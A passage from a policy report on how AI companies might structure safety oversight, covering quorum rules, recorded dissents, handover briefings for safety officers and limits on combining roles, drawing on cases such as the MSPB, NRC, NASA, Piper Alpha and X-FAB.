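Terms of 18 months, with two expiring every six months, would bring in new people faster. But the appointer could then appoint a majority within 6 to 12 months, which is short enough for a chief executive to wait out a stubborn committee.

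No study cited here tests term length in a field that moves this fast, so any figure is a judgment. Three-year terms, with two of six seats expiring each year, seem reasonable if members are also protected from removal. A ban on reappointment would free members from having to please whoever appoints them, but the company would have to find at least two new experts a year in a small field where many candidates work for competitors. Letting the board renew each member once would make the seats easier to fill.

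The company can give the committee up-to-date knowledge without shortening anyone's term. It could hire non-voting specialists for a few months to explain a new testing method or a new kind of attack.

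## Quorum rules and recorded dissent

Staggered terms determine when a seat comes up for renewal, but they don't require anyone to fill it. A committee of six can therefore shrink to two without anyone breaking a rule. Whoever sets up the committee has to decide how many members must take part for a decision to count, and what the company may do when too few are left.

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must attend for a vote to be valid, and it is easy to confuse with the majority, the number of votes needed to pass a decision. On a committee of six with a quorum of four, three votes are enough to approve a release if only four members attend. With a quorum of three, two votes can be enough. A company that wants four members behind every approval has to require four votes, however many people attend.

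A veto lets one member block a decision. A high quorum gives a small group similar power, because if five of six members must attend, any two can stop the committee from acting by staying away. A chair's casting vote decides ties, which a committee of six can easily produce. Treating a tied vote on a release as a refusal is safer, because otherwise a chief executive who picks the chair would need only two other friendly members to get the release approved.

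### How often a committee of six falls short

As members leave, a low quorum lets too few of them keep making decisions, while a high one soon blocks every decision. The choice therefore depends partly on how often the committee would fail to meet each quorum.

Suppose each seat on the invented company's committee has an available member 80% of the time, independently of the others, with vacancies, illness and holidays accounting for the rest. The chance that exactly two members are available is 15 × 0.8² × 0.2⁴, or 1.5%. Adding the much smaller chances of one and of none gives a 1.7% chance of missing a quorum of three. The chance rises to 9.9% for a quorum of four and 34.5% for a quorum of five.

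Like the earlier calculation about deputies, these figures don't account for people's tendency to leave together. Suppose the company spends a tenth of its time recovering from a quarrel or a reorganisation, and each seat has an available member 35% of the time during those periods and 85% of the time otherwise. The average is still 80%.

| Quorum | Votes that can approve a release if only a quorum attends | Time without a quorum, independent absences | Time without a quorum, clustered absences |
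| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of six | 2 | 1.7% (6 days a year) | 7.0% (26 days) |
| Four of six | 3 | 9.9% (36 days) | 13.1% (48 days) |
| Five of six | 3 | 34.5% (126 days) | 29.9% (109 days) |

Clustering hurts the quorum that looked safest the most, making it fail four times as often. A quorum of five fails whenever two people are away, and it does slightly better than before because clustering leaves fewer ordinary days on which that happens. But clustering also makes the gaps longer and causes them at worse times. A holiday ends in a week or two, while a company may need months to replace four people who resigned over a release, and that release may still be waiting for a decision.

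Alternates, who attend when a regular member cannot, help in the same way as a deputy. With two alternates who are as available as the members, the committee would miss a quorum of four 1.0% of the time if absences were independent, and 7.3% of the time if the same bad periods affected the alternates too. Alternates should therefore come from outside the group that a quarrel is likely to split.

### The Merit Systems Protection Board

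The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from federal employees who say the government dismissed or punished them unlawfully. The president nominates and the Senate confirms its three members, who serve staggered seven-year terms. The board needs two members to decide a case. Robbins (2019), in *Prepared Statement of Mark A. Robbins*, told a congressional committee that a 1978 law had staggered the terms precisely to prevent all three seats from falling vacant together. Robbins was then the only member left, and his term ended that night.

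The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) lost its quorum after one member left in March 2015, another left in January 2017, and nobody replaced either of them. It had no quorum from 7 January 2017 to 3 March 2022, and 3,793 cases were waiting at its headquarters by the end, according to the MSPB's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*. It had lacked a quorum only once before, for four and a half weeks in 2003.

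Nobody seems to have set out to disable the board. Robbins blamed the timing of the departures, slow background checks and the Senate's calendar, among other things. President Trump took a year to nominate two members, according to WHYY's *Memos to nobody*. Senate Democrats then refused to let the Senate confirm the two Republican nominees without a full debate, and the nominations lapsed when that Congress ended.

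The staff could still work under powers the board had delegated to them while it had a quorum. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases and issued more than 11,000 initial decisions in the first two years. An initial decision became final if neither side asked the board to review it. Lawyers defended the board's earlier rulings in court, and mediators kept settling disputes. Under a 2018 policy, the clerk could close a case if whoever had asked for a review withdrew the request.

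Requests for review piled up because staff lawyers could draft decisions but nobody could issue them. Employees could go to a federal court instead, but that was expensive, most had no lawyer, and they kept applying to the board at the usual rate. The MSPB's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Lack of Board Quorum* (2019) told employees that the 35-day deadline for applying remained in force. The board also could not publish its studies of the civil service or issue regulations, including any guidance on a new whistleblower law.

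Congress quickly fixed one part of this problem. The board can order a pause in a dismissal or transfer while investigators check whether it was retaliation against a whistleblower. Extending a pause had required a quorum, but in 2017 Congress let a single member do it. When Robbins left, the board had no members, so no one could extend a pause. Under the board's continuity plan, the general counsel took over administration but could not vote on cases.

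The board took three years to clear the cases that had built up over five. It started with cases whose precedents would settle many others, and with many of the oldest cases. Half the cases remained in August 2023 and nine in March 2025. By then the board was short of members again, because Trump had removed one and another had retired. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, about 1,300 requests for review were pending in September 2025, and the board regained a quorum that October.

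The delegated work continued because someone had written the delegations before the seats emptied. The length of the gap had more to do with whom it harmed, mainly employees and agencies with pending cases, who had no say in appointments. The president and the Senate could have ended the gap, but it affected them very little.

### What a missing quorum should mean for a release

An AI company can decide in advance who bears the burden of a missing quorum. If a release cannot go ahead without a quorum, the delay falls on the chief executive, who wants the release and can press for new appointments. If leadership can decide alone, it has no reason to hurry to fill the empty seats and some reason not to. OpenAI has taken the second approach, since its leadership can decide without the SAG.

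There are arguments for letting a release proceed without a quorum. An advisory committee informs a decision that somebody else is responsible for, and members who can halt a release by staying away have more power than the company gave them. A release can also improve safety if the new model fixes a weakness in the old one. A company will probably rewrite a rule that blocks its main product for months. A chief executive in a hurry may also fill the seats with whoever is available and agreeable to reach a quorum.

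Most of these problems are easier to handle if the rule separates steps that add risk from steps that reduce it. Without a quorum, the company should still be able to withdraw a model, restrict access or strengthen a safeguard, but new releases and weaker safeguards should wait until there is one. The committee can also delegate in advance small updates to staff, within written limits, as the MSPB did with initial decisions.

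If the safety committee still lacks a quorum after two weeks, the release decision could reasonably pass to a committee of the board. With a quorum of four and independent absences, about one release in ten would be ready on a day without a quorum, but many of those gaps would come from holidays and illness, and most would end within two weeks. The board should also fill the safety committee's seats and be able to remove a member who repeatedly stays away without a good reason. Quorum rules can do little if the board doesn't want to staff the safety committee.

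### What a dissent contains and who reads it

Robbins kept reading cases and recording his votes for most of his time alone, and had finished 1,520 files when the Associated Press reported on his work in a story that WHYY republished. He knew there was "zero chance" that the votes would count, because a new board would start afresh. New members could still read his notes. A recorded dissent can be useful to people who never met its author, even though a vote lapses when the person who cast it leaves.

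Suppose the invented company's committee approves a model by four votes to two, after tests suggest that it gives a novice little help in making a weapon. The two dissenters think the testers made too few attempts. Two years later, all six members have left, and their replacements have to judge a stronger model on the same test. The approval alone would make the test look like settled practice, but with the dissent on record, the new members also know which part of the evidence was weak and what further testing might have resolved the disagreement.

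The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a good template for a recorded dissent. Under its staff directive (NRC, 2023), a dissenter must summarise the position they disagree with and identify the document that contains it. They explain their own view, why it matters for safety, what could happen if the agency does not adopt it, and what they would do instead. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

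An AI company could also record what evidence would change the dissenter's mind, so that a successor has something to check. The record could list absent members and vacant seats, since a three-to-nothing vote on a depleted committee looks unanimous in a summary.

The dissent should go to the board committee that can reverse the decision, before the release if there is time. If it goes only to the chief executive, the person who overruled the dissenter controls the record. The company should also require a written reply, because the majority may have been right and successors need to know why it was unpersuaded.

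### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

NRC staff who disagree with a draft can file a non-concurrence before the agency settles its position. Once the position is established, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion.

The agency then normally appoints a panel of three, including one person from a list that the dissenter may supply. The chair normally comes from another office and cannot be the dissenter's direct boss or that boss's superior. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the dissenter, investigates and writes a report. The panel must ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. A senior manager, who is not bound by the report, then decides and explains the decision in writing. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

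The panels can respond to dissent in great detail. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), on a nuclear plant in Washington state, the panel answered the dissenter point by point. The dissenter complained, for example, that an inspection report did not make clear who had identified a problem in one of the plant's departments. The panel reread the section, concluded that the plant's owner had identified the problem, and rejected the complaint.

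Dissenters have also won. According to *Obstruction of Injustice*, a commentary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which monitors the nuclear industry, one panel upheld contentions that the agency had wrongly dismissed safety concerns. Another agreed with a staff member that the agency had penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska for things that broke no rule. The process has therefore corrected excessive strictness as well as laxity, so a company can't assume that safety dissenters will always argue for delay.

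One weakness is that the head of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides the case, and so has to judge criticism of their staff's work and perhaps their own. The appeal helps, but an AI company would do better to send the dissent straight to people who took no part in the original decision.

Slow decisions on dissents have been a larger problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a plant whose licence let it run a reactor for up to 10 days with one of its emergency diesel generators out of action. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, the agency agreed, and staff filed dissents. Until recently, the NRC aimed to decide dissents within 135 business days, or about six months, so a decision on that schedule would come long after the 62 days had run out.

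In March 2026, the agency changed its targets to 11 to 21 business days for deciding differing professional opinions and 11 to 15 for non-concurrences, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers will work on a dissent full time, and a new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance for safety so that minor issues use fewer resources. Two trial cases, both non-concurrences, took 7.5 business days on average. AI companies release models often, so they need something close to the new timetable. The screening is risky, though, because a dissenter may be arguing that colleagues have underrated the issue.

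Staff rarely use these processes. The NRC (2014) reported that they filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and 2014, of which the agency decided 24. It surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. These are good results, but the survey left out everyone who had quit, the people most likely to have had a bad experience.

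A study of reprisals that the NRC released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) is less encouraging. In a 2015 staff survey, about a third of employees thought using the two processes harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. The agency's inspector general found several employees whose performance ratings fell right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the reason. The share of staff who said it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with most of the gain before 2009.

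The number of filings doesn't show whether the process works. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, pointed out that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Managers and staff he interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep the programmes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. An AI company's board should be careful in interpreting a year without dissents, which could mean agreement or fear. An anonymous survey of members would help it tell the two apart.

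### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. In its guidance *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA concedes that in some of its tragedies, people held technically sound views that never reached the decision-makers. The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 2023). NASA responded with separate chains of authority for engineering, safety and health, which run alongside each project's managers.

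Those chains handle what NASA now calls a Formal Dissent. A team member who disagrees with a decision can either accept and fully support it or ask for a Formal Dissent. Under NASA's (2023) policy, both sides then jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present the dispute together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal level by level, up to the head of the agency. A manager who overrules the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above. The relevant technical authority makes sure the outcome is documented.

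The joint statement of facts is the part most worth copying. A successor who reads two rival memos has to work out whether the writers disagreed about the test results or only about how much risk to accept. A page of agreed facts makes that clear. Writing it takes some cooperation, so an AI company would need a fallback if one side refuses or the company has already dismissed the dissenter.

Experienced engineers do use the dissent process. Hyde and colleagues each presented a dissent of their own, on a spacecraft's emergency control mode, a laser instrument and a classification question, but they were more worried about people who don't file one. In their account, the most common cause of what they call "churn" is that a project has accepted a risk, someone still strongly disagrees, and nobody files a dissent that would force a resolution.

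There is much less evidence on the results of NASA's process than on the NRC's. Harrison's comparison of several organisations found that NASA measured its process only through questions in staff surveys. New procedures also did not change the culture quickly. Members of the task group that oversaw the shuttle's return to flight added their own observations, published by SpaceRef, on "persistent cultural symptoms" at the agency.

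In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator what they called a formal dissent from sweeping cuts and changes at the agency (Flying, 2025). NASA designed its formal dissent process for objecting to a specific decision with a technical rationale, and the letter was closer to a petition. An AI company should expect similar letters when staff object to its whole direction, and should say in advance where they go.

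### Candour and legal exposure

One objection to written dissents is that people speak less freely when they expect others to read their words later. The evidence on careers at the NRC supports this objection, as does an episode in *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the US watchdog group POGO. Senior American officials told a government oversight office in confidential interviews that they had profound doubts about the war in Afghanistan, and the *Washington Post* published the interviews in 2019. Some of those officials might have said less if they had expected publication.

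The record of a dissent doesn't have to include the discussion, however. Members can argue freely and change their minds, and the company keeps only their final positions and reasons. The NRC also lets a dissenter act through a manager who keeps their name confidential, though it warns that it cannot guarantee confidentiality. On a committee of six, everyone will guess the author anyway, so protection from removal matters more than anonymity. Visibility isn't always harmful, either. Harrison's review noted that the US Food and Drug Administration got better survey results after it made differing opinions much more visible.

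Routine dissents are a smaller risk. Nervous members could attach one to every approval to protect themselves, and successors would stop reading them. NASA's rule that a dissent needs a clear and sound rationale, not just vague opposition, is a sensible safeguard. Staff at the NRC file about ten objections a year or fewer, against thousands of decisions, so overuse seems unlikely.

The legal objection is harder to answer. If a model causes serious harm, the victims' lawyers will ask for every document in which someone warned of it, and a signed dissent is nearly ideal evidence that the company knew. The NRC withheld parts of its study of reprisals under a government privilege for internal deliberations, which a private company cannot use. Sending each dissent through the legal department would not help much, because attorney-client privilege covers legal advice, not ordinary judgments about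 safety. It could also keep the dissent from the successors who need it.

A company without formal dissents will still have the same warnings in emails and chat messages, phrased less carefully and left unanswered. A formal dissent with a reasoned reply at least shows that the company considered the risk, but an unanswered one is probably worse for the company than none, which is another reason to require a reply. Staff with no safe way to object internally may also keep quiet or, as the NRC study warned, take their concerns to legislators or the press.

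Some legal exposure is useful too, because a chief executive who knows that a court may one day read the dissent has a reason to read it before then. The company's lawyers will see this exposure as a drawback, and they will often be advising the people who decide whether to adopt the requirement. It is therefore more likely to survive if the board writes it into the committee's charter before anyone has dissented.

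## Mandatory handover briefings

A handover briefing is meant to give the next officer knowledge that recorded dissents miss. A recorded dissent preserves a disagreement over a formal decision, but much of what an officer knows never reaches a formal decision, because it came up in a phone call or because the officer looked into a worry and dropped it.

In a handover briefing, the outgoing officer tells their successor which documents to read first and what they think of them. Similar company practices don't provide this guidance. In an exit interview, the personnel department asks departing employees why they are leaving, and the successor rarely sees the answers. A job description lists the same duties for a post regardless of who holds it. General record-keeping stores everything, so a new officer with access to 4,000 documents still doesn't know which few to read first.

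### What only the outgoing officer knows

Suppose the invented company's officer approved a model in March after a trial in which 40 novices tried to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Those with the model got 31% of the steps right on average, and those without it got 24%. The officer thought a gap this small could easily be due to chance in such a small trial, and decided to ask for a trial with 150 people if a later model passed 35%. In the approval, the officer wrote only that the model gave novices no significant help. In September, novices using the next model get 36% of the steps right. A new officer who knows only that the company approved a model at 31% sees a small rise and no reason for a larger trial.

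Concerns that an officer has stopped pursuing leave even less trace. An officer may stop pursuing a weak safeguard because an engineering manager has promised to fix it by the autumn. If the officer leaves in July, nobody will know to check that the fix is made. London Underground lost safety proposals in a similar way before the 1987 King's Cross station fire. After earlier fires, staff had proposed cleaning the escalators' running tracks better and replacing wood with metal. In a 2018 speech on the warning signs before major accidents, Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, said that apparently nobody "owned" the proposals or made sure that the right managers considered them.

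An officer may also have made promises to outside evaluators, who test models for the company before release. For example, the officer may have told an evaluator by phone that it would have two weeks with the next model, or agreed which results it could publish. After the officer leaves, only the evaluator knows about the promise, and a successor who unknowingly breaks it will seem to be acting in bad faith.

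### Structured handovers in nine hospitals

The strongest evidence that a structured handover prevents harm comes from hospitals, where doctors pass on their patients at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a programme called I-PASS on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name stands for the steps of a handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points. The hospitals also trained junior doctors through workshops and role-play, and senior doctors watched handovers and gave feedback.

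Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched patient records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They agreed about 70% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

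The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The rate of unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals simply had healthier patients in the second period. Oral handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so other changes in the same period may have contributed. The nurses who collected the data also knew whether the programme had started. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that rise could be chance. One hospital had the largest fall, from 54.0 to 29.8, and without it the overall reduction is about 17%. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, including the three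 where errors did not fall significantly. Because the hospitals introduced every part of the programme together, Starmer and colleagues could not tell which part mattered most.

Later studies provide stronger evidence that the training improves handovers than that it improves patient outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better 18 months after the training. Readmissions and complications such as urinary infections did not change significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a small before-and-after audit, found that doctors at a Sudanese teaching hospital improved on every element of the checklist.

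The main difficulty is getting doctors to keep using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic template raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Another limitation is that most of the evidence comes from doctors in training. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites lasting safety gains in a range of settings, but does not settle how well the method works for experienced doctors, who are more similar to safety officers.

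### From a hospital shift to a safety officer

A new safety officer is in much the same position as a doctor starting a night shift. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes how the night doctor takes on more patients than usual, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior colleagues.

Most of the medical checklist also works for oversight roles. Instead of rating illness severity, the predecessor ranks open matters by urgency. The plan to run a larger trial if a model passes 35% is a contingency plan. For the last step, the successor can summarize the file in their own words and ask the predecessor to correct the summary.

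Diagnostic errors dropped by more than a third, while medication errors, about half of the total, barely changed. This is also encouraging, because an officer's work is closer to diagnosis than to giving out drugs.

Handovers between AI safety officers differ greatly from those between hospital doctors. Junior doctors hand over patients every day and improve with practice, but an officer may do it once in several years. The day doctor is usually back within a day or so and can answer questions. Apart from embarrassment, a doctor has little reason to hide anything from the night shift, while an officer leaving after a quarrel may have several reasons to do so. Hospitals can count errors within months, but a company may not learn for years that an officer misjudged a threshold, if it ever does.

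The 23% figure therefore can't predict what a safety officer's handover would achieve. However, the hospital studies make it plausible that a fixed format, with training, conveys more of the important information with little added burden.

### Piper Alpha

Explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on the night of 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the disaster most likely began when the night shift started a pump without knowing that one of its safety valves was missing.

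The platform had two pumps for injecting condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas, into the oil export line. On the day of the disaster the spare was out of service for repair. Under a separate work permit, a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve for testing and loosely fitted a metal plate over the opening. The crew didn't finish before the shift ended, so their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day without telling the operators.

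According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry's report, the crews discussed the pump repair at the shift change, but nobody mentioned the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log recorded it. The two permits did not refer to each other. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade, not by location, as Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha*. An operator who checked might still have missed the second permit.

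The working pump stopped at about 21:45. The operators knew the repair hadn't started, so restarting the spare seemed reasonable. The first explosion came about 15 minutes later.

The shifts did talk to each other that evening, but Cullen recalled that the company had no set procedure for handovers and did little, if anything, to monitor them. A checklist or a single file for each pump might have prompted someone to ask about other work on the same pump.

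Suppose an AI company's safety officer approves a model on condition that a filter blocks dangerous biology questions, and the engineering team later notes in its own tracker that it has switched the filter off for repair. A new officer who reads only the approvals might then let the company offer the model to more customers. The company should keep all its records about a model together, whichever team wrote them.

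Managers at Piper Alpha also had a warning before the 1988 disaster. In September 1987 a rigger died in an accident that the inquiry linked partly to missing information from the day shift. The company investigated, but its report did not examine the quality of the handover. Managers did not independently review the permit system either. According to the inquiry, they assumed that they "knew that things were going all right" because the safety operator who monitored the system reported no problems. A senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about the system at a meeting at the company's headquarters earlier in 1988.

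The case has limits as evidence because most of the physical evidence sank and the inquiry had to rely heavily on witnesses. The failed handover also explains the first explosion better than it explains the death toll. The platform's fire pumps were on manual control, and the crew could not reach them. Gas lines from neighbouring platforms then ruptured and fed the fire.

### The UK rule for senior managers

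UK financial regulators have made handover a legal duty. The FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material* requires banks, many insurers and certain other firms to take all reasonable steps to give new senior managers the information they could reasonably expect to need by the day they start, or when their responsibilities change. The manager's supervisors must receive the material too. For the roles it approves, the PRA requires firms to provide the information before the person begins. Both regulators also require firms to have a written handover policy and keep records of what they did.

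Under the FCA's guidance, firms should include in the briefing any unresolved or possible rule breaches and any concerns a regulator has raised and not yet closed. They should identify the most pressing issues and include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The predecessor should contribute what they know, including their opinions, perhaps by writing a "handover certificate". The FCA accepts that this will sometimes be impractical.

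The duty falls on the firm, which makes sense because the predecessor may be ill, uncooperative or dead. Firms commonly prepare for this by asking each senior manager to keep a "living will", according to *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019), a note from the UK industry body TISA. The living will records how the manager is dealing with current issues and where the key papers are, and the manager revisits it often. Quarterly updates are typical, according to slides by the consultancy Deloitte (2020). The law firm Walker Morris, in *The impact on onboarding and exit procedures of Senior Managers*, advises firms to arrange a meeting between the outgoing and incoming managers as well, where possible.

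The UK rule is good evidence that a regulator can ask for written opinions and that firms can make a habit of providing them. But we can't tell from it whether handovers prevent harm, because nobody has counted errors before and after the rule, as the hospitals did with their handovers. Handovers are not on the FCA's list of areas it changed in April 2026 to reduce unnecessary burdens on firms, so it may consider this requirement worth the burden.

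### A handover file for a safety officer

A safety officer's file could have six parts. The examples come from the invented company.

| Part of the file | What the officer writes | Example entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open noncompliance reports | What staff allege, who is investigating, what nobody knows yet, and the next date | "A team may have skipped a test in May. Security is checking the logs and will report by 20 June." |
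| Pending risk decisions | The question, the evidence so far, the deadline, and which way the officer leans | "Wider access to the March model. I lean towards refusing until the filter works again." |
| Past interpretations of the framework | The disputed words, the reading the officer chose, the readings they rejected, and the version of the policy | "I read 'significant help' as a gap that a larger trial would confirm, and rejected a fixed percentage." |
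| Dissents | A link to each dissent and its reply, and any later evidence on who was right | "Two members wanted more test attempts. The June results support them." |
| Commitments to outsiders | Who promised what to whom, by when, and whether anyone wrote it down | "I told the evaluator by phone that it would have two weeks with the next model." |
| Known weak evidence | The results the officer trusts least, and what should trigger a new test | "The trial had only 40 people. Run one with 150 if a model passes 35%." |

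The briefing should begin with a one-page list of the most urgent matters, grouped by model where possible so that related problems appear together. On Piper Alpha, two permits for work on the same pump were kept separately, and the night shift restarted the pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed.

The handover file should leave out the names of employees who reported noncompliance, because they may have reported it in confidence and the next officer may be the person they complained about. The outgoing officer can give the names to a designated board member instead. Complaints about the outgoing officer should not pass through that officer, so the board has to brief the successor on them separately.

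Security is a second concern, because a file that lists a company's weakest safeguards would be useful to an attacker. The file can state that a weakness exists and where to find the details, which stay in a more restricted system. Similarly, the FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* allows a firm to build its "responsibilities map", which shows who is in charge of what, from several files if a single list shows where each one is. The FCA also expects a small, simple firm's map to be short, perhaps one sheet of paper. A developer with five safety staff could manage with a few pages.

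Successors can also inherit their predecessor's mistakes along with the reasoning. For two or three of the closest decisions, the successor could read the test results and write down a judgment before opening the predecessor's note. If the two judgments differ, the board learns that the decision depended on who made it.

An unused file will probably get worse over time, as handovers did in some hospitals. Someone outside the officer's team could try twice a year to answer a few questions from the file alone, such as what the company has promised its evaluators. Managers at Piper Alpha could have found the gaps in their permit system with a similar check. A deputy who has attended the main reviews can fill some gaps from memory, but may leave at the same time as the officer.

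### When the holder leaves in a dispute

A dismissed officer may have no time to write a briefing. In April 2026 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority added an example of abrupt departures to its guidance on temporary stand-ins. It covers managers who leave over poor performance and managers sent home for their notice period because they are joining a competitor. The stand-in may never speak to the predecessor and would then have only what the predecessor had already written.

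The officer therefore has to keep the file current throughout their time in the post. If they update it every quarter and leave without warning, it will be about six and a half weeks old on average. When Anthropic was revising its safety policy roughly once a month in 2026, such a file would have been at least one version behind on average. It would be better to write each entry on the day of the decision and review the whole file every month. With two important decisions a week, 20 minutes for each entry and two hours for the monthly review, this takes a little over an hour a week, or about 3% of a 40-hour week.

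The officer should send a copy to the board's safety committee after each review, and the board's secretary should store it where neither the officer nor the chief executive can change it. The board should also keep old versions. The FCA treats past versions of a firm's responsibilities map as an important part of the firm's records, and many insurers must keep each one for ten years after replacing it. Old versions can provide evidence for either side in a dispute. If a dismissed officer alleges that the company ignored a dangerous result, for example, the board can check whether the officer recorded it at the time.

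The company should also let a dismissed officer add a final statement, perhaps within five working days, and through a board member if the company has already cut off the officer's access. Severance pay should not depend on the statement's contents. The company can attach a reply, and the successor should receive both. If the successor wants to talk to the predecessor, a director should arrange the conversation, because a manager involved in the dismissal has an interest in what the two discuss.

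Lodging the file with the board may make it less candid. An officer who knows that directors will read every entry may write more cautiously or mainly to protect themselves, and a chief executive who dislikes an entry may press the officer to soften it. The board can reduce this problem by meeting the officer in private a few times a year and asking what they have left out.

If the company abolishes the post, there is no successor to brief, so the board should not let the officer's duties lapse until it has assigned every open item in the file to a named person.

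## Limits on one person holding several roles

A handover briefing works best when the person leaving held only one post. Someone who leaves three posts takes the knowledge of all three with them, and there may be nobody left who worked closely enough on any of them to fill the gaps in the handover file.

A role-combination limit bars one person from holding certain posts at the same time. A company may adopt one to prevent conflicts of interest, in which the duties of one post give the holder a reason to do another badly, or to keep a single departure from emptying several posts.

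Combining roles can leave several gaps when the holder departs, or it can create a conflict of interest. A board secretary who also takes the safety committee's minutes, stores the handover files and receives staff complaints has no strong reason to do any of these jobs badly, but their departure would leave four jobs to fill. A safety officer who also manages the launch schedule holds only two posts, but has a reason to approve every launch on time. Some AI developers combine senior posts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also a senior executive, and OpenAI merged its safety and research leadership in 2026.

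### Three gaps on one day

Suppose the invented company's safety officer also chairs the safety committee and heads research, and leaves abruptly on a Friday. On Monday nobody can approve a release or order the research teams to repeat a test, and the committee has no chair and only five members. If each of the five is available 80% of the time, the committee will miss its quorum of four on 26% of days, up from 10% with all six seats filled.

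When one person who holds three posts leaves, each vacancy makes the others harder to fill. If three people held the posts, the head of research could tell an acting officer what the next model would probably be able to do, and the chair could explain the committee's past votes. Combining the posts also lets the chief executive fill all three after dismissing one person.

One advantage of combining the posts is that the company has to deal with departures less often. Suppose again that people stay 18 months on average and that each search takes 4 months. If three people hold the posts and leave independently, at least one post is empty 45% of the time, but all three are empty at once for only about 2 days a year. If one person holds all three, the posts are empty only 18% of the time, but they are always empty together, for about 66 days a year. A company can usually work around one vacancy,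 so having all three posts empty for 66 days is probably worse than having one empty more often.

The search may also take longer, since few people can do all three jobs. If it takes 8 months, all three posts are empty at once 31% of the time, or about 112 days a year. The company could split the posts to hire faster, but it would be redrawing its reporting lines during a vacancy.

### Data protection officers and the X-FAB case

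A conflict of interest can do damage even without turnover. Suppose the officer who planned a larger novice trial for any model that passed 35% also heads research and has promised the next model by June. If that model reaches 36%, the larger trial would delay the officer's own project, and even an honest person could easily decide that one percentage point doesn't matter.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer to advise them on the law and monitor whether they follow it. The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer may have other duties, but the organisation must ensure that these create no conflict of interest.

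The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what counts as a conflict in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC worked for X-FAB, a German company, and chaired its works council, the body that represents staff. In 2015 he also became data protection officer of X-FAB, its parent and the parent's other German subsidiaries. In December 2017, at the request of the regional data protection authority, all of them dismissed him from that post with immediate effect. He sued to keep the post at X-FAB and won in two German courts, but the company appealed and the case reached the CJEU.

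The CJEU held that the regulation does not bar a data protection officer from other work in principle. But the officer may not have duties that would lead them to decide why and how the organisation processes personal data, because they must review those decisions independently. National courts must judge each case on all its circumstances, including the organisation's structure and internal policies. According to the law firm Matheson, in *Two hats, many clashes*, a common example of a conflict is a data protection officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer.

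For an AI company, the equivalent rule would bar the safety officer from any post that decides what the company trains, how it trains it or when it releases it. This clearly rules out the head of research. The head of security is a harder case, because safety frameworks also cover protection against theft of the model, so the officer would be judging their own team's work. The company could let the head of security serve as safety officer and have someone else handle security questions.

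FC's case also shows how slow a case-by-case test can be. The CJEU ruled more than five years after his dismissal, and it left the German courts to decide whether his two roles conflicted. A company's board should decide whether roles conflict before it appoints anyone. FC also held the same post at several companies, to keep their standards uniform, so one authority's objection put the post in doubt at all of them on the same day.

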